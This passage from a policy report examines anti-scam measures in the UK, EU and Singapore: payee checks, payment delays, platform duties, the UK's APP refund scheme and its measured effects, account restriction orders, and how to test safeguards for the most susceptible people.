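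The evidence for these rules is indirect. In the first half of 2026, Singapore's police recorded 391 cases in which scammers used a hijacked WhatsApp account to ask its owner's contacts for money. Victims typically realised they had been scammed only when they checked with the real owner, so checking before they paid could have prevented the loss. Sender authentication would not have helped, because the messages came from a friend's account. Replying in the same chat would only have reached the scammer.

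Companies can require call-backs, for instance by refusing to pay a supplier's new bank account until a second employee has confirmed it by phone. This would protect employees who suspect nothing. The Arup employee checked with head office only after paying.

### Checking and delaying payments

The UK's Confirmation of Payee service compares the name a payer types with the name on the receiving account. The largest banking groups introduced it from 2020, covering about 90% of transactions on the two main systems for bank transfers. Even so, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), victims of authorised push payment (APP) scams, who send the money themselves, lost £460 million in 2023. Losses might have been higher without the check, but it cannot help when the scammer supplies the account holder's real name. A payer may also believe the scammer's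 excuse for a mismatch.

Delays give people time to think or talk to someone. Singapore's major banks impose a waiting period when customers raise their transfer limits, and hold or block some payments that would drain a large account. A planned EU regulation would set a default delay of four hours before a higher limit takes effect, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). Customers can switch the delay off, but that change is also delayed, so a scammer can't persuade someone to remove the protection during a single call.

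A four-hour delay could stop a scam that relies on a fake emergency, but it would do little against one that lasts for months. Romance scam victims make an average of 9.7 payments before they realise what has happened, according to the banking trade association UK Finance (2026).

A trusted contact could help in these longer scams. In 2026, Singapore's compulsory retirement savings fund began letting members name up to two people who receive copies of notifications about important transactions. The contact is not under the scammer's influence, but has to read the notification and react in time. The member has to sign up beforehand and choose someone honest. It is too early to know how much the service helps.

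### Duties on platforms and phone companies

Checking an advertiser once can protect everyone who would have seen the advertisement. Under rules issued in August 2026, designated online services in Singapore must verify that advertisers of financial services hold a licence. This should stop some fake investment advertisements, even if the celebrity in them looks convincing, but not scams that begin with a private message. In December 2026, the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements (PYMNTS, *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections*, 2026).

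In the first half of 2026, 58% of UK authorised push payment (APP) fraud cases started on online platforms and 16% on phone networks, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Platforms and phone networks each accounted for a third of the losses. UK Finance wants both industries to take more responsibility, since only banks currently refund victims. Banks would gain from sharing the cost of refunds, but they are right that a platform can stop a scam before the victim sees it.

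### How the UK repays victims

Since 7 October 2024, UK banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which the victim is tricked into sending money. The victim's bank normally pays within five business days, and the firm that received the money bears half the cost. The bank must refund up to £85,000, but may deduct an excess of up to £100. If someone loses £5,000 and the bank deducts the full excess, the victim gets back £4,900 and each firm bears £2,450.

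The rules cover individuals, very small businesses and charities, but only for transfers within the UK. They exclude payments to crypto exchanges and most payments between a person's own accounts.

A bank can refuse a refund if the customer was too careless. The Payment Systems Regulator's *The Consumer Standard of Caution Exception* (2023) lists four things that a bank may expect of customers:

- They take account of warnings from their bank or the police.
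- They report the scam promptly, and within 13 months of the last payment.
- They answer the bank's reasonable questions.
- They report the scam to the police or let the bank do so.

None of these requires the customer to recognise a fake face or voice. A bank also can't refuse reimbursement just because the customer broke one of them. It must prove gross negligence, which means "a very significant degree of carelessness", according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Scams engagement Session 5* (2024). Warnings must also be specific to the payment, so showing everyone the same pop-up doesn't protect the bank. This standard demands much less of people than the EU's average-consumer test does.

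Vulnerable customers don't have to meet even this standard, and banks can't deduct the excess from their refunds. The regulator defines them as people whose circumstances make them "especially susceptible to harm". But the exemption applies only if the vulnerability materially affected the person's ability to protect themselves from that scam, so being old or ill isn't enough on its own.

Banks apply this test very differently. Frontier Economics found that the share of claims in which firms judged the customer vulnerable ranged from 2% to 38%. Differences in their customers may explain some of this range, but its width suggests that two banks could judge the same person differently. Before the scheme began, the charity Age UK had asked in its *Consultation response CP22/4* for all firms to use the broadest definition consistently.

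The inconsistency in who is classed as vulnerable usually matters little, because firms refuse only about 3% of claims on the grounds that the customer was careless. At most banks, the classification affects little more than the £100 excess. At one firm, however, these refusals made up more than a quarter of cases, so being classed as vulnerable could decide whether someone got their savings back.

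### Has the UK scheme worked?

More victims are getting their money back. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that firms returned £316 million, or 88% of qualifying losses, between October 2024 and March 2026. Frontier Economics looked at all domestic APP losses, including many that fall outside the rules, and found that the share refunded rose from 54% to 65%. That share still ranged from 21% to 94% between firms, partly because they recorded their data differently.

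It is less clear whether the scheme reduced fraud. Frontier Economics estimates that the value of APP scams fell by 21%, or £73 million a year, compared with 2023, but UK Finance reports that APP fraud rose by 19% in 2025. Both figures could be right, because the two organisations counted differently. Frontier Economics counted scams by payment date and included only those that victims reported within six months, while UK Finance counted claims by the date firms closed them. UK Finance's 2025 figures therefore include many older investment scams. They also include payments abroad and losses by businesses.

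The fraud rate fell most at the firms that had received the most fraudulent money relative to their size, and so had the most to lose. It fell by between 52% and 94% at the five highest, but by no more than 23% at the five lowest, some of which saw no fall at all. Firms with unusually high fraud might have improved anyway, but probably not by this much. Several firms told Frontier Economics that having to pay refunds had prompted them to invest in prevention.

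But the fall may not have lasted. UK Finance recorded 25% more APP cases in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and losses rose by 22%. Reporting delays probably don't explain the whole increase, because about 69% of the cases were purchase scams, in which buyers usually find out fairly soon that nothing has arrived.

Some fraud also moved elsewhere. Losses on international payments, which the rules exclude, grew by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. Frontier Economics puts the scheme's net benefit at £17 million to £29 million a year after firms' extra costs. If the scheme caused all of the growth in international fraud, and if scams that take longer to come to light fell as much as others, the estimate drops to between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain.

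The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023) reports that many payment firms predicted customers would become careless once they expected refunds. The regulator sees no sign of this, since firms still rarely refuse refunds for carelessness. That is weak evidence, because banks say the carelessness standard is hard to enforce, and only 24% of consumers knew about the refund policy in January 2025. Carelessness could still grow as more customers learn that they can get refunds.

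Low awareness also leaves victims without refunds. In a survey by the Payment Systems Regulator (2025), over a third of victims said they had received nothing, and about half of those had never asked. Victims can get a refund without spotting the scam in time, but they must eventually realise what happened, overcome any shame and make a claim. Banks could reduce this problem by contacting likely victims themselves.

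### Narrower refunds and frozen accounts

The planned EU regulation would refund people only when a scammer impersonates their own bank through a channel that appears to be the bank's. The bank would have 15 business days to pay or explain its refusal, and would have to prove any gross negligence by the customer. Someone who paid after hearing a grandson's cloned voice would get nothing under this rule, but the UK scheme could cover the same payment. The European Parliament's final vote is due on 14 December 2026, and most of the rules would apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force.

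Since July 2025, police in Singapore who believe someone is about to send money to a scammer have been able to order banks to restrict that person's accounts. The order suspends transfers, cash machine access and credit, but the person can apply for money for living expenses. It lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it up to five times, according to The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams*.

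Police use this power as a last resort, for people who still believe the scammer after officers have tried to persuade them otherwise. They had issued only 18 orders by the end of June 2026. Ten of the first 12 people affected asked for money for daily expenses, and the police approved their requests, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). Two orders had already reached the maximum number of extensions. The ministry has shelved a milder option, such as a spending limit, because banks would have to change their systems significantly.

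These orders severely interfere with an adult's control over their own money. But they depend on what is happening to the person now, not on their age or a test score. This fits the evidence that susceptibility varies with the situation. Eighteen orders are too few to explain any change in Singapore's total losses, and the number alone doesn't show whether the people affected stayed safe afterwards.

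### Protect everyone, or only those at most risk?

Identifying susceptible people in advance would be much harder. Suppose that 10,000 of a bank's million customers will lose money to a scam next year. A respectable screening tool might flag 60% of them and 10% of everyone else. It would then miss 4,000 future victims and flag 105,000 people, 94% of whom would not have been defrauded.

Screening has drawbacks even when it is accurate. A bank might need to know about a customer's dementia, bereavement or debts, and people may hide these if they find the label "vulnerable" humiliating. Banks might also use the information to avoid risky customers instead of helping them. Before the UK scheme began, the consultancy FINTRAIL warned in *Implications of the new regime* that banks could drop people they expected to be defrauded.

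Scammers could also steal the resulting list and use it like the ones that Epsilon's employees sold.

Universal defaults avoid most of these problems. A delay on raising limits reveals nothing about a customer if every account has one. Defaults also protect people who are vulnerable for only a week and those who would never sign up for help. About 589,000 people in Singapore have used a voluntary service to lock savings away from digital transfers, but such services may appeal most to people who are already careful.

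A default protection has to be mild enough for everyone to tolerate. Few customers would accept a month-long freeze on every account, but a four-hour delay does too little for someone who has believed a scammer for six months. The best combination is probably mild protection for everyone, with stronger measures that customers can choose for themselves or that a suspicious payment triggers. Neither kind of stronger measure requires the bank to keep a permanent list of customers it considers gullible.

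### How to test a safeguard for unequal viewers

Total scam losses can fall while older people see little improvement, as seems to have happened in Singapore. Losses there fell by 18% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, but the average loss among victims aged 65 and over rose from S$35,374 to S$42,347. If the police's age percentages apply to all cases, this group lost roughly S$100 million in each period, while everyone else's losses fell by more than a fifth. A few very large cases could have affected these figures.

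Researchers should therefore report results by group and for the worst-off tenth, those most likely to be deceived without the safeguard. Safeguards can rank differently on the two measures. In this invented trial, 1,000 people each receive one simulated scam, and the figures show how many would pay.

| | Other 900 people | Worst-off 100 | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 36 (4%) | 40 (40%) | 76 (7.6%) |
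| Warning on the screen | 9 (1%) | 38 (38%) | 47 (4.7%) |
| Automatic hold on the payment | 27 (3%) | 24 (24%) | 51 (5.1%) |

The warning works better on average, but the hold works much better for the worst-off tenth. If every victim loses the same amount, the warning also prevents more losses overall. The hold prevents more if victims in the worst-off tenth lose at least 1.3 times as much as other victims.

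Researchers can't identify the worst-off tenth from a single simulated scam, because each person either pays or doesn't, and some who pay are just unlucky. They should instead rank people beforehand, using a separate test or several earlier simulations, then randomly assign the safeguards. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 38% and 24% at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 170 people from the worst-off tenth for each safeguard. A random sample would need about 1,700 people per safeguard to contain that many, so it would be cheaper to deliberately recruit extra people from that tenth.

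A trial also has to count false alarms. Frontier Economics estimates that APP scams account for about £116 of every £1 million sent through Faster Payments, the UK's main instant transfer system. A control that stopped every scam but wrongly held 1% of genuine payments by value would hold about £86 of genuine money for every £1 of fraud. For labels and detectors, the equivalent measure is the share of genuine content that people wrongly reject. Trials should also report false alarms by group, since repeated holds could fall mostly on people whose ordinary payments look unusual to a bank.

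Finally, participants shouldn't know when the fake is coming, as in Yu and colleagues' simulated government call. An ethics board would need to approve the deception. Researchers could ask people to agree to occasional simulated scams over the following year, without saying when or how they would arrive.
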